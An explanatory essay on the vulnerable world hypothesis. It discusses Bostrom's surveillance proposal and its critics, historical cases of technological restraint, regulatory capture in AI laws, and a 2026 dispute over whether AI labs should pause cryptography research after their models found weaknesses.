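If nuclear weapons were easy to make, punishment would not be enough to prevent their use. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city and could not be deterred, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide. Persuading half of them to give up the idea would help only a little. Suppose the number of attackers needed to devastate civilization could be anywhere from one to 100,000, with each factor of ten equally likely. Cutting the number of attackers from 8,000 to 4,000 would prevent the disaster only if the number needed were between those two figures, and the chance of that is 6%.

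Governments would have to catch attackers before they act. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI scans the recordings, and officers investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Some authority would also have to make every country take part, since one that refused could shelter an attacker.

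He does not conclude that the world should build this system. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also recommends narrower measures, such as background checks for workers in certain laboratories and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy the machines that make it. These measures resemble the ordinary tools of regulated development, but they would cover only some of the possible dangers. Surveillance on the scale of the Panopticon would take years to build, and the world might not have that long after a dangerous discovery.

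### Is the cure worse?

A government able to watch everyone could itself cause a catastrophe. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, points out that states have carried out many of the largest killings in history. The Khmer Rouge killed nearly a fifth of Cambodia's population, a larger share than the 15% in Bostrom's definition of devastation. If one government ruled the world, its victims would have nowhere to flee. The essay adds that such a government would want nuclear weapons and powerful AI to keep itself in power, two of the technologies that most worry people who fear black balls.

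Bostrom acknowledges much of this danger. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end for good. He replies that governments may build mass surveillance anyway, in a panic after some disaster, and that a system designed in calmer times could have better safeguards. For example, several independent bodies might have to give permission before anyone could see a recording. This is a reason to design safeguards early, but it does not show that they would survive a government determined to remove them. If a surveillance state removed a 5% risk of devastation but had a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, most people would be better off without it, though nobody has a good estimate of either probability.

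The same essay also objects that some balls change the color of others. A vaccine invented today can make a virus invented tomorrow much less dangerous. If every dangerous invention has an antidote, the essay argues, people should draw many balls at once, because the two may then come out together. That is true, but the gain can be small. Suppose an urn holds 100 inventions, one of them dangerous and another its antidote. If people draw one at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out before the dangerous invention or with it about 55% of the time.

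Funding the antidote first would do much better if somebody could recognize it, but the essay doubts that governments can. Clumsy rules may slow antidotes along with dangers, and the most dangerous users may ignore them. Lasers could make it cheaper to enrich uranium for both power plants and bombs. If the United States or the United Nations banned the method, companies that make reactor fuel would comply, but North Korea might not. This is a good objection to a ban that nobody can enforce, but it applies less to rules about DNA orders, because a supplier can refuse to sell to a suspicious customer.

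In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes an opposite to Bostrom's hypothesis, the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that any technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without stronger policing or world government. Nielsen says he has implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously.

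Nielsen shows how a civilization could miss such a danger by describing a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain covered by a thin protective coating. Fires would not start there naturally, so its inhabitants would have no reason to fear them. But once their chemists learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the sand burning over a vast area. Centuries of invention without catastrophe would have given them no warning. Nielsen wants to keep free institutions while making protective technology more profitable, perhaps by taxing dangerous AI somewhat as governments tax carbon. Such a tax would be far less oppressive than making everyone wear a camera, but it would not stop the few people who want destruction for its own sake.

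### When have people held back?

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Matthijs Maas collected examples of technologies that people delayed or abandoned. Countries pursued or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs and abandoned most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Nobody built the bomb Edward Teller planned, which would have been about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

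Historians probably undercount the weapons that states considered but abandoned, because abandoned plans stay secret or get little attention, while the weapons that states built are well known. Suppose governments considered 40 dangerous weapons, built 20 and dropped 20, and historians know about all the built ones but only five of the dropped ones. Among the known cases, governments held back 20% of the time, but the true figure is 50%. Maas adds that people may later assume an abandoned technology could never have worked.

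But many projects ended for reasons unrelated to danger. Nuclear-powered aircraft were expensive as well as risky, conflicts of interest among French officials ended the hovertrain project, and for centuries the English built no mechanized sawmills because many people wrongly believed Parliament had banned them. If 15 of the 20 dropped weapons in the example were too expensive, governments turned down only five of the 25 they could afford, which is 20% again.

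Restraint by most countries may also not be enough. Most nuclear weapons programs ended, but nine countries have the bomb. Ending those programs still helped, because having fewer nuclear powers probably lowers the chance of war. But with a self-spreading microbe, a single country that went ahead could undo the restraint of all the others.

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts studied three technologies that people held back even though they could have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials. According to a report on his findings, much of the restraint came from strong social norms, especially when regulators enforced them, and a few scientists can have a lot of influence. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research, the number of papers on it rose more than 20-fold in two years.

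The main weakness of this evidence is that it isn't clear who could have profited by going ahead. Everyone would share the benefits of a cooler planet, and a vaccine company might have earned little extra by finishing two months sooner. The cases are good evidence that people will give up something valuable to society, but weaker evidence that a company will give up a fortune that its rival could take.

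Maas expects restraint on AI to be harder than in many of his examples. Technologies were easier to abandon when they took many years to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled them, or when the public disliked them. AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed training in 2026, so rivals can hold back for a while, but neither could make anyone else do the same.

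### Who benefits from costly rules?

A limit that binds everyone may still favor some companies over others. Critics of regulation worry about *regulatory capture*, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Established companies may welcome expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford. If complying with a license costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.25% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, but half from one with $100 million.

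Driving out small developers can make a catastrophe less likely. If a rule reduces ten developers to three, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly going ahead with a dangerous project, the chance that at least one does so falls from 65% to 27%. But the remaining three would have more power over prices and politicians, and might later persuade the government to weaken the rule. Someone who wants fewer developers for safety reasons should therefore also want stronger oversight of those that remain.

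A rule's design is better evidence of what the rule will do than a company's motive for supporting it, since a selfish company can support a good rule. A safety rule should apply to whatever is dangerous, including what established companies already sell. A newcomer should be able to satisfy it by showing that a product is safe, and people with no stake in the industry should set the standard and check the results. The state laws that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers fail this test, because they applied no matter how safe the cars were.

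By this standard, the American AI laws don't look like an attempt to keep out newcomers, since their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers. The industry's influence shows instead in what the laws omit, such as the independent audits that New York dropped. Critics who look only for overly strict rules could miss this kind of capture.

OpenAI's proposed limits on capability are harder to classify. They would restrict the most advanced models first, including OpenAI's own, and give weaker rivals time to catch up. But if OpenAI helped choose how capability is measured, it could favor a measure that suited its own methods. An independent body could reduce this problem by choosing the measure and running the tests itself.

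### The dispute over cryptography

In December 2026 a dispute arose over whether American companies should pause a dangerous line of research that foreign rivals might continue. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and reported them to the US government. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect American ones, then asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report relayed in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

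The request may have been narrower than that. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes it as a request to leave such work to small, clearly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. It also quotes Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirming a new and valid discovery. He added that there was no immediate danger.

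Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI had restricted access to the findings and were withholding the methods, but they announced no pause in their joint statement on December 5. They pointed out that laboratories outside the United States also do research, and urged everyone to switch to newer standards that are designed to resist quantum computers and do not share the weaknesses. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) favors careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

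Goldwasser's argument is strong if many groups can do the work. Suppose ten groups each have a 10% chance of finding a particular weakness this year. If two of them, both American companies, stop looking, the chance that somebody finds it falls only from 65% to 57%, and the finder is then more likely to be someone who would exploit it without warning anyone. The argument is weaker if no other group has comparable AI models, since a pause would then gain more time.

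It also depends on having a defense ready. OpenAI and Anthropic expect to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, so finding the weaknesses early helped them protect themselves. Nobody has a comparable defense against a mirror bacterium. Learning how to make such a bacterium would add to the danger without giving people a way to remove it, even if a rival might also learn how.

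Both sides accept that the methods should stay secret for now, so they disagree less than the word "pause" suggests. They differ over who may continue the research and how closely the NSA should supervise it. Close supervision could prevent a leak, but it could also let the agency learn of a weakness first and use it for spying before anyone fixed it. The companies have their own reason to resist supervision, because they want to keep control of their research. If an independent panel decided when to disclose each weakness, neither the agency nor the companies would control that decision alone.
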